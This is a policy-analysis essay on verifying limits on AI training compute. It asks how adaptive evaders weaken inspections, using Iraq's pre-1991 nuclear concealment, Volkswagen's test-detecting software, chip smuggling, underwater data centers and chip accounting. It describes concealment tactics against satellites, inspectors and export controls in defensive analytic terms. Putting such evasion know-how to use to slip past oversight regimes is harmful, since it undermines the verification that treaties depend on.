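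Inspectors can check for a shared blind spot by describing a facility that every method would miss and judging how plausible it is. One example is a site with 1,000 chips bought before tracking began, its own generator and a few dozen loyal staff. It would be hard to pick out on satellite images and would appear in neither the utility's records nor the chip-tracking system. Whistleblowers and interviews would probably not reveal it either, so detection would depend mainly on intelligence agencies. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, such a site could be a violation, and it would fall in the shared blind spot unless those agencies had a real chance of finding it. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, it would be far too small to matter.

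## Evaders who learn how the inspections work

Somebody would have to plan around the inspectors to build a site with untracked chips, its own generator and a few dozen loyal staff. People who build a hidden facility can study the inspections before they decide what kind to build, but the blind-share formula treats b as a fixed property of hidden facilities.

Before construction, evaders can use what they learn to pick a design that inspectors are unlikely to find. Once inspections have begun, they can move or alter a facility that has escaped detection so far. They can also conclude that they would probably be caught, and not build at all. Hiding better raises b, but deciding not to build lowers the prior, so a rival's knowledge of the inspections doesn't always hurt the inspectors.

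### What the choice of design does to the numbers

With b at 10%, ten of the 100 hidden facilities in the 1,000 look-alike countries escape every inspection, and the probability levels off at 1.1%. Suppose instead that the builders have read the inspectors' manuals and talked to people who have hosted inspections, so 60 of the 100 choose a design that no inspection can find. Inspectors eventually find the other 40. Of the 960 countries that still have a clean record, 60 have a facility, so the probability cannot fall below 6.3%. Under the benchmark, a single clean inspection lowers the probability further than that.

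Builders who adapt only after inspections begin weaken the inspections less, because inspectors find some of them before they can adapt. Suppose there are 100 facilities and b, the share in the blind spot, starts at 10%. Each round finds half of the findable facilities, and owners then move a fifth of the remaining findable ones into the blind spot. The first round finds 45 of the 90 findable facilities, and owners then move nine of the other 45, leaving 36 findable for the second round. In the end, 25 facilities escape: the 10 that started in the blind spot and 15 that moved there.

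| What builders do | Facilities that inspectors eventually find | Facilities that escape | Lowest probability after many clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the inspections (b = 10%) | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |
| A fifth of the findable survivors adapt after each round | 75 | 25 | 2.7% |
| All the findable survivors adapt after the first round | 45 | 55 | 5.8% |
| Most choose a hard-to-find design at the start (b = 60%) | 40 | 60 | 6.3% |

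If all the survivors adapt after the first round, every later inspection has a likelihood ratio of 1. The figures of 60% and one fifth are invented, but the comparison suggests that what builders know before the first inspection matters a lot.

The same knowledge undermines the obvious way to measure d, which is to test a method on data centers whose locations are already known. If the method finds 90 out of 100, inspectors may put d at 90%, and a single clean result would then lower the 10% estimate to 1.1%. But the owners of those 100 data centers had no reason to disguise them. A builder who knows that the method looks for cooling equipment will hide it. If that cuts the chance of detection to 10%, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 9.1%. The satellite-image classifier behind Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold was also tested on known data centers. Adding previously discovered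 hidden sites to the test would help a little, but the sample would still lack the best-hidden ones.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq spent the 1980s trying to build nuclear weapons while international inspectors visited its main nuclear research center twice a year. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq was building with French help at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad.

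David Kay, who led three inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War, said in a talk titled *Iraqi Inspections* (1993) that an Iraqi government task force had debated whether to leave the treaty. The scientists wanted to leave, but the diplomats argued that leaving would attract attention to the secret program. Saddam Hussein asked Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who became the program's scientific head, whether staying in the treaty would hinder the program, and by Jaffar's own account he immediately answered no.

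The inspections gave him good reason to say so. They covered four places at Tuwaitha: two research reactors, a fuel store and a small laboratory for making fuel. Leslie Thorne, a former member of the IAEA team that investigated Iraq in 1991, says these made up little more than a quarter of the site's area. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that before the war the agency's only information about Iraq came from these visits and from speculation in the press. Kay counts 80 other buildings that the inspectors never asked to enter. Dimitri Perricos, who led the first team after the war, was surprised by the site's size, according to the Washington Institute.

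*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations among former inspectors recorded for PNNL, an American national laboratory, adds details of the routine. Escorts stayed close to the inspectors, and earth banks at least 30 meters high hid much of the complex. The inspectors came every April and November, and Jacques Baute, who later directed the IAEA's Iraq office, points out that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else between visits.

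Kay and Baute disagree about whose fault this was. Kay thinks the agency probably had the right to see the other buildings and should have asked, since even a refusal would have been informative. Baute blames governments' general assumption that states would keep their promises, which left inspectors to check only what a state had declared. On either view, the visits had almost no chance of finding undeclared work.

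The secret activity was extensive, and most of it began in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself (Baute 2004, *Timeline Iraq*). Iraq enriched uranium mainly with calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb from the more common kind. Iraq later declared that calutrons at Tuwaitha had produced 640 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 7.2%, and those at a second plant, Tarmiya, 685 grams at 3%, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. That was far too little for a weapon, but the program was growing quickly. It employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, by the estimate of Davis and Kay (1992) in *Iraq’s Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, and was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

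Participants later described how closely Iraq had studied its nuclear inspectors. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* draws on Kay and on Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who defected. Baghdad knew the IAEA's procedures thoroughly because an Iraqi physicist had served as one of the agency's inspectors. At Tuwaitha, staff spent days rehearsing answers to possible questions, and escorts then led inspectors along paths that kept the secret buildings out of view. Iraq also planned around the inspection schedule. After the routine inspection of November 1990, it planned to divert its highly enriched reactor fuel and turn it into metal for a bomb by April 1991, when the next visit would normally have taken place.

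Iraq also prepared for satellites. The United States had shared intelligence with Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War, and Kay says Iraqi analysts used it to work out how the Americans collected their data. At Tarmiya, Iraq buried a power line that carried 150 megawatts over 25 kilometers, because someone had told the builders that photo interpreters look for power. The plant had no security fence, since a military exclusion zone already surrounded it, and no anti-aircraft guns. American interpreters had a tip that Tarmiya might be a nuclear site, but they dismissed the tip because they saw no power line, fence or guns.

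Iraq even took the searchers into account when it chose to enrich uranium with calutrons. The United States had abandoned calutrons in the 1940s for a more efficient process, and in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000), Kay says that Jaffar knew nobody would look for them. Baute points to another advantage. Iraq's other main enrichment project used gas centrifuges, and Iraq had to buy parts for them abroad, which left "footprints" that foreign agencies could have followed. Iraq could make calutrons almost entirely at home, and hardly anyone outside the core group seems to have known about them.

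### How the Iraqi program came out

The program was exposed only after the Gulf War, when UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Even then, the first team found no proof when it visited Tuwaitha and Tarmiya in May. It did notice that Tarmiya's electricity supply was far too large for a transformer factory, which is what Iraq claimed the site was. Veterans of America's World War II program then studied the team's photographs and recognized the layout of a calutron plant.

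Luck also helped. As the team was leaving, satellite pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried near Tuwaitha. Kay says that the photo interpreter on duty happened to have seen the same shapes in pictures of another bombed site. A second team went to find the discs in late June. At first it gave notice of where it was going, as the agency always had, and the Iraqis either refused entry or moved the equipment before the team arrived. Kay then told his escorts only that he was heading "toward" a base the team had already visited, and turned off at a different one. The commander kept the team out but let a few inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed the calutron magnets on the trucks. On July 7, Iraq declared three enrichment programs.

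Two visits a year to Iraq for a decade make about 20 clean inspections. If an analyst had treated them as independent and given each a 50% chance of detecting a secret program, which was too high, a 10% suspicion would have fallen to about one in nine million. The inspectors failed mostly because their rights were narrow, and that would have been true even if Iraq had learned nothing about their habits. Knowing those habits made Iraq confident enough to put secret laboratories on the same site as the inspected reactors.

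The evidence about what evaders learned also comes mostly from recollections, though the buried power line and the convoy are harder to doubt. Jaffar and Hamza both had some reason to make the program look clever, and Baute warns that human sources can embellish or invent.

### Cars that recognized the test

Unlike the inspectors in Iraq, who were in the wrong buildings, the regulators in the Volkswagen emissions case were testing the right cars and still found nothing. Before a car model can be sold in the United States, it has to meet emissions limits in a laboratory test that follows a fixed driving pattern. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the regulators' finding that these inputs "precisely track" the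 federal test.

When Volkswagen's software detected an emissions test, it turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the violation covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015. About 482,000 of the cars were in the United States, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*.

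A car with this software was as likely to pass its tenth laboratory test as its first. Further passes therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and seven model years of passes gave regulators no more assurance about cheating than one would have. The laboratory test may well have been excellent at catching cars that polluted because of poor engineering, but a high detection probability measured on those cars would have been useless for estimating the chance of catching cars designed to pass it.

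Road tests exposed the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesels, a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5, on the road as well as in the laboratory. The university's 2014 analysis found raised emissions in older Volkswagens and newer ones with a different exhaust treatment system, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Federal and Californian regulators investigated and demanded an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18.

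The road measurements succeeded because the software relied on recognizing a particular pattern, which ordinary driving doesn't follow. They did not have to be more precise than the laboratory's. Running the laboratory test on more cars, or on random dates, would have changed nothing. A visit to a suspected data center could fail in the same way if the operators knew what it involved and when it would happen. They could switch the chips off, or truck them away as the Iraqis did with their magnets.

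### Chip buyers who work around export controls

Iraq and Volkswagen each faced a fixed routine, and neither case involved computer chips. Chip smuggling offers more direct evidence about AI. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China and some other countries. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study from the research organization C4ADS, concludes that China has shown a "sustained and adaptive" ability to obtain these chips anyway by exploiting gaps between jurisdictions. It describes universities that bought restricted chips through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Other chips probably went through intermediaries in several Asian countries, and the owners of some importers are hard to identify.

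Smugglers' use of several routes at once suggests that closing one would leave others open, although it does not prove that they switched routes because of enforcement. A buyer who has learned which sales the authorities examine could therefore get past all the chip-based layers of verification through a single purchase they don't examine.

However, Kondi found these cases in government procurement records, trade data and company registers. The buyers had adapted to export controls but still left documents that an outside researcher could read. Kondi thinks the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, so the documents are little help in estimating how many buyers left none.

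### What adapting costs, and who learns faster

Hiding a facility is expensive. Iraq paid for a long buried power line and chose an enrichment method that other states had abandoned as inefficient. A developer who splits a training run across many small sites, each with its own generator, would also pay more than one who builds a single large hall. If hiding costs enough, some builders will settle for a smaller facility or a less careful disguise, and b will be lower than a list of possible hiding methods suggests.

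The extra cost can be small, though. Kay once tried to persuade the Iraqis to name their supplier of maraging steel, a tightly controlled material used in centrifuges, by arguing that the supplier must have charged extra for the risk. Jaffar produced the invoice, and the price was only a few cents per pound above the world market price. States may also be willing to pay a lot. Davis and Kay valued Iraq's program at $5 billion to $10 billion.

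Adapting can also leave new traces, though a trace lowers b only if somebody is in a position to notice it. Iraq revealed its magnets by moving them. In a passage from Gudrun Harrer's history of the inspections, reproduced in Milan's *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, Jaffar complains that one cover-up led to another and that the effort "never failed to boomerang". He was talking about the period after the war, when inspectors could go anywhere and foreign governments were giving them intelligence. In the 1980s, according to Baute, Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge parts had left clear signs in open sources, but the IAEA was not looking at those sources.

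Inspectors also learn. After 1991, they used swipe samples, which pick up microscopic particles of nuclear material from surfaces, to show that supposedly innocent Iraqi plants had handled uranium. From August 1994, they kept a permanent team in Baghdad and stopped announcing visits. In 1997, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The US regulator responded to Volkswagen's deception by adding tests for similar software.

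But all of these improvements came after someone had exposed the cheating. Builders can learn from every visit, because they know the hidden facility exists and a clean inspection shows them that the disguise works. Inspectors who find nothing know only that they found nothing, so they learn mainly from their rare successes. Cheats can also learn from one another. Khadduri, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, claimed that Iran had benefited from Iraq's experience, according to Ynetnews.

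The builder's advantage has limits, because a builder who is wrong about the inspectors' methods may mistakenly put a facility where they can detect it. Iraqi officials misjudged what the inspectors could do even after studying them for a decade. During the second inspection, they drove Kay's team to the wrong place and insisted it was the right one, apparently unaware that the team had a satellite navigation receiver.

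Unpredictable timing makes learning even harder. If inspectors had visited Tuwaitha at random times, Iraq could not have counted on several undisturbed months in the inspected buildings, and its plan to divert the reactor fuel after the November visit would have been much riskier. But random visits only help against concealment that depends on knowing when inspectors will come, so they would have made no difference to the buildings that inspectors never entered.

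### Builders who decide not to build

The best reason to hope that knowledge of the inspections will help the inspectors is that it may deter builders. If it deters half of the would-be builders, whatever their designs, the prior falls from 10% to 5%. With b at 60%, clean results can then lower the probability to 3.1% at best, compared with 6.3% without deterrence. That is still well above the 1.1% possible when builders ignore the inspections. To get back to 1.1%, the prior would have to fall to 1.8%, so more than four in five would-be builders would have to give up.

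The states that give up will probably not be a random selection. A state with a disused mine and a loyal staff is less likely to be caught than one that would have to build in the open. In the example with b at 60%, if the 40 builders with findable designs all give up and the other 60 go ahead, the prior falls to 6%. It stays there however many times inspectors look, because they will find nothing in any of the 1,000 countries. The inspections have prevented 40 violations, which may justify their whole cost, but their clean results provide no evidence about whether a country is complying.

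An analyst also has to avoid counting deterrence twice. If the 10% already reflects the rival's knowledge of the inspections, the analyst should not lower it again to account for deterrence.

Deterrence depends on how likely the builder thinks detection is, whether or not that belief is accurate. It failed in Iraq before 1991 because Jaffar could tell Saddam with complete assurance that the inspections wouldn't matter. Kay thought the most important task for any future inspection regime was to make that assurance impossible. Revealing what inspectors can detect may deter some builders, but it also helps others find designs that will escape detection.

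Some evidence suggests that the much stronger inspections after 1991 deterred Iraq. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, called them an important deterrent to resuming the weapons program, in a statement quoted in *UN Inspections in Iraq* (2020). Baute concedes that deterrence is hard to measure, but judges that the inspections prevented any banned activity on a significant scale. In March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and the search that followed found nothing to contradict the agency. Kay, who had been a prominent critic of the UN inspections before he led that search, found that inspections and sanctions had worked better than the critics thought, and he stood by that finding when the Arms Control Association asked him about it.

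The inspections were only part of the reason, because Iraq was also under sanctions and inspectors had already destroyed its equipment and the buildings made for it. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that a rival has always adapted. In the late 1990s, the Middle East Policy Council's article repeated claims that Iraq had moved its nuclear weapons work to places the inspectors did not visit. Baute complains that, during the years without inspections, people accepted the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence without question.

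Inspectors who fear a clever evader can reasonably assume a high value of b and conclude that clean results provide little assurance. But they can't treat a clean result as a sign of guilt, because even if b were 100%, a clean inspection would leave the odds of guilt unchanged.

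## Ways of hiding that nobody has considered

Even a high value of b covers only the hiding methods that somebody has thought of. Analysts who worry about disused mines can estimate how many builders have access to one and raise b to match, but they can't do this for a method that has never occurred to them. They give that method a probability of zero without deciding to, and readers can't detect the omission from the final number.

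### A row missing from the table

An analyst might estimate d by listing the designs a builder could choose and judging how common each would be and how likely one inspection is to find it.

| Design | Share of hidden facilities | Chance that one inspection finds it | Contribution to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hall above ground | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Disguised industrial building | 30% | 30% | 9% |
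| Disused mine | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | | 50% |

These invented figures give the 50% used in the standing example. The mine is a known weakness, and the analyst can see how much it matters by changing its share. If 40% of hidden facilities were in mines and 30% in large halls, d would fall to 35%. But the shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a data center on the seabed. That option has no row in the table, and changing the numbers in the existing rows won't show the analyst how much the omission matters.

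Builders have a reason to look for missing rows. For Iraq, the gap in other people's analysis was part of the appeal of calutrons.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied the same problem in calculations of catastrophic risk. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

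P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it were. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance of a mistake, and a more precise calculation would hardly change it.

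A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a reasonable estimate for expert work. The paper cites an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred articles if every article got the scrutiny given to those in top journals. It also gives examples of omissions by careful people with a lot at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

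In another of its examples, physicists calculated that an American particle collider had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

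For inspections, X is a hidden facility and A is a sound estimate of d. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole estimate is wrong and that, if so, the inspections cannot find the facility at all. Clean results would then mean nothing, and the probability would stay at 10%. If the estimate is right, ten clean results reduce it to 0.011%. The weighted sum is

0.95 × 0.011% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.51%

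The exact answer is slightly higher, at 0.56%, because ten clean results also raise the probability that the estimate is wrong from 5% to 5.5%.

| Clean results | Probability of a facility, benchmark | With a 5% chance that the estimate of d is wrong | Part of the remaining probability that comes from the possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 30% |
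| 5 | 0.35% | 0.88% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.011% | 0.56% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 0.55% | over 99.9% |

After one clean result, the possible flaw makes almost no difference. Ord and colleagues find the same for risks in general, since an error term that changes 10% to 10.001% deserves little attention. After ten clean results, the possible flaw accounts for nearly all the remaining probability, and ten more clean results would barely lower it.

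The arithmetic is the same as for a blind share of 5%, but the results across many countries differ. Among the 1,000 look-alike countries, a 5% blind share means that inspectors eventually find 95 of the 100 facilities, whereas a 5% chance that the estimate is wrong means that they will probably find all 100 but may find none. A single discovery anywhere would therefore rule out the worst case, in which the inspections never work, but it would reveal little about the blind share. An inspectorate that has never found anything cannot rule out either problem. Adding a 5% chance of a flaw to a 10% blind share raises the level at which the probability settles from 1.1% to 1.6%.

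The 5% is as arbitrary as the other figures in the example, and a wrong estimate need not mean that the inspections are useless. If d were really 10% in the flawed case, ten clean results would leave a probability of 0.20%. If the inspections were useless in the flawed case but that case had a probability of only 1%, they would leave 0.12%. Both figures are more than ten times the benchmark. A mistake could also have made the inspections look worse than they are. Ord and colleagues accept this but note that a very small probability can rise much further than it can fall. If half of the 5% stood for inspections with a detection probability of 90% and the other half for useless ones, ten clean results would still leave 0.29%.

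### Underwater data centers

People had suggested that a state might hide a data center on the seabed, but until recently nobody had seriously assessed whether an underwater site could handle a large training run, or whether inspectors could detect it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, published in September 2026 by James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser, examines both questions.

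An underwater data center consists of sealed pods that get power and data through a cable from shore and release their heat into the sea. Existing ones are small. Microsoft kept a 240 kW pod with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, operates pods of about 400 servers each off Hainan. Teague and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, including servers and network switches. At 2 MW per pod, which is more than any independently verified pod has drawn, the run would require 75 to 100 pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

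Power would not be a serious obstacle for an undersea data center, because submarine cables already carry around 1,000 MW. Cooling would be easier than on land, but maintenance would be hard. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Technicians fix many common faults by hand, for instance by reseating a network connector or cleaning dust off a fiber. In current undersea designs, they can't reach a failed part until a ship has raised the whole pod.

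The servers in Microsoft's underwater pod failed about an eighth as often as comparable ones on land, probably in part because the pod was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside to bump into things. But Teague and colleagues point out that a cleaner atmosphere does not reduce optical connection failures, which may be the worst problem in a large run. A state could install many spare chips and links and abandon whatever breaks. They think only a well-resourced state could manage this, that it would take a great deal of money and time, and that it would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency.

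How easily anyone could detect such a site depends on when they look.

| Method | During construction | During operation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal satellites | – | Only in shallow, calm water | Currents carry the heat away |
| Underwater microphones | – | Within roughly 5 to 20 km | Wind farms, ships and pumps hum at the same pitch |
| Optical and radar satellites | Shipyards and cable-laying ships | Only ships that come for maintenance | Work done before the agreement leaves nothing to see |

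Thermal detection is weak along open coasts because currents dilute the heat. If 200 MW of heat enters a current 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep, the water warms by less than 0.3 °C as long as it moves faster than 0.17 meters per second. Most open coasts have faster currents than that, and sea temperatures naturally vary by at least as much. In the nearly still water of a lake, a similar calculation gives a rise of 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which satellites could detect. A builder would therefore have to avoid lakes and sheltered bays, where secret construction might otherwise seem easiest.

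Microphones listening for an underwater data center would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Even if they picked up a hum, investigators would probably need an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm its source. Construction is much easier to spot. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, which takes the same skill as building pressure-resistant pods. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them could lay the power cable. Analysts can follow most of these ships through their transponders and look more closely at any that switch them off.

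Teague and colleagues conclude that cheaters are comparatively unlikely to use underwater sites, but that the "residual risk is non-zero". They consider mines and ordinary industrial buildings easier for a cheater to use, because technicians can get in and equipment can arrive in normal shipments.

Suppose an analyst who has read the study adds a row for the seabed. The analyst assigns it 2% of hidden facilities and expects satellites to expose four out of five of those during construction. If later searches can't find the rest, 0.4% of hidden facilities escape detection. That row alone would keep the probability of a hidden facility from falling below 0.04%, about four times the benchmark figure after ten clean results. So even an unlikely route can matter more than all the routes inspectors have already searched many times. But examining a route can also reduce suspicion. An analyst who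 had assigned a tenth of hidden facilities to the seabed out of vague fear would now have good reason to lower that share.

### Training across many small sites

Researchers have paid much less attention to spreading hidden chips across many small sites. The 100,000 H100s in Scher and Thiergart's example could occupy 1,000 shipping containers instead of 20 data centers. Distance usually makes this hard, because chips working on one model have to exchange a lot of data. If developers find training methods that need less communication, they will be able to use smaller, more scattered sites.

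Koopmanschap and Barten list such low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make any limit harder to enforce, and warn that it could let a forbidden run fit into smaller facilities or even onto consumer graphics cards. But their analysis covers only specialized AI chips and leaves consumer cards to further research. An inspectorate that adopted the same scope would in effect assume that nobody can break the limit with consumer cards. That may well be true for now, but the assumption should be listed in its own row.

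### Suspicion that no search can refute

The most serious objection to adding a catch-all term for unimagined hiding methods is that a hostile government could abuse it. However many searches come back clean, that government can insist that there must be a hidden facility somewhere nobody has thought of. Inspectors can't refute this by searching, because they can search only the places somebody has thought of. An innocent state would then have no way to clear itself, and inspections would lose much of their purpose.

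*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar objection to arguments about catastrophic risk, known as "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, the objection goes, then a large enough claimed disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply is less helpful for inspections, because the probability in dispute after many clean results may be well below 1%.

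Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil would destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply to critics that their argument still doesn't forbid dropping one, because *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The risk of a hidden data center doesn't cancel out in this way, because states have both a motive and a plausible way to build one. But acting on suspicion has risks too, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed.

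Bayes' rule limits how much suspicion a catch-all for unknown hiding methods can justify. A state that starts with a 10% suspicion and a 5% chance that its estimate is wrong should lower its suspicion to 0.56% after ten clean results. If it raises the 5% after each clean search by more than the slight increase that the rule allows, it has stopped learning from the evidence. It should also allow for detection methods that nobody has considered. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of these restricted chips in Chinese AI models. A smuggler who had planned only for customs officers might not have expected anyone to look for evidence in the models.

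This limits the abuse but doesn't fully answer the objection. Choosing 5% instead of 1% or 20% still matters a great deal, and more searches of the same kind cannot determine which figure is right.

### Every hiding place needs chips

A better approach is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on how a builder hides. Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument, independent of the first, reduces the chance that both are wrong. Their example is the safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes it made would quickly decay. In case that was wrong, they also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, naturally formed ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

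Accounting for the world's chips can help inspectors rule out hiding places that nobody has considered. A run that needs 100,000 H100s needs them wherever it is hidden, whether on the seabed, in a mine or in a thousand containers. If auditors could show that fewer than 100,000 were unaccounted for worldwide, they would have ruled out a hidden run of that size anywhere.

The accounts already identify the owners of most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The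 "chips" in these figures appear to be H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Tracing most of them is easier because five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

A limit of one million H100s is real but very loose. At the speed assumed earlier for a typical training run, that many chips would reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed ceilings, in about a month. To rule out a 10^27 FLOP run lasting a hundred days, auditors would have to account for all but 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, and about 5% is now unaccounted for. To rule out a one-month run at the lowest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for all but 0.005%.

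Until the gap is that small, the accounts limit how large a hidden facility could be but don't make its existence much less likely, because they would show a shortfall whether or not anyone had built one. Suppose auditors closed the gap and the accounts then ruled out a violation, except for a 5% chance that they were wrong. If the accounts and the searches failed independently, the probability of a violation after ten clean searches would fall from 0.56% to 0.03%. The failures probably wouldn't be completely independent, because a state that planned far enough ahead could buy chips before tracking began and also choose an unexpected place to put them.

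### How many chips smugglers have moved

Chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls are a test of how well anyone can keep track of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's.

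Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips reaching Chinese users. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

- **Chips leaving the supply chain.** Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion or disappearance of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusted this for doubtful allegations and for cases that nobody has discovered, which gave a middle estimate of about 530,000.
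- **Chips on sale in China.** Journalists had counted dozens of sellers and reported the size of some deals. Multiplying the number of sellers by their likely sales, and adding chips that bypass such sellers, gave about 700,000.

The first method requires guessing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, centered on 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. So the chip accounts, like the searches, depend on an uncertain detection probability. The second method doesn't use that guess, so its rough agreement with the first is somewhat reassuring.

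Even the low end of the range would be enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days if one developer had all the chips, but nothing suggests that one does. Many sellers handle dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, and most of the buyers probably want them for ordinary commercial work. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a more recent and higher estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be around 1.5 million H100s at about one kilowatt each.

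Comparing records can also reveal possible smuggling when nobody knows the method. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it gives investigators a place to look.

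### What chip accounts miss

Knowing who owns AI chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's AI computing power to companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that it had identified the buildings for only 15%, in an effort aimed at the largest sites. Newer accounts trace chips to countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures are useful for judging how much computing power a state has, but not for finding where it is kept.

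The recorded owner of chips may not have them. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A count based on purchases would have shown all 136,000 under Megaspeed's name throughout, whether or not the company still had them.

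The ownership figures are also estimates. Epoch AI infers them from company revenues, analysts' reports and news of large purchases, and leaves out unsold stock that manufacturers still hold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which supplies the totals, covers five chip designers, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Older chips add little to the global total because sales have grown so fast, but they could matter a lot under a ceiling low enough that a thousand H100-equivalents would violate it.

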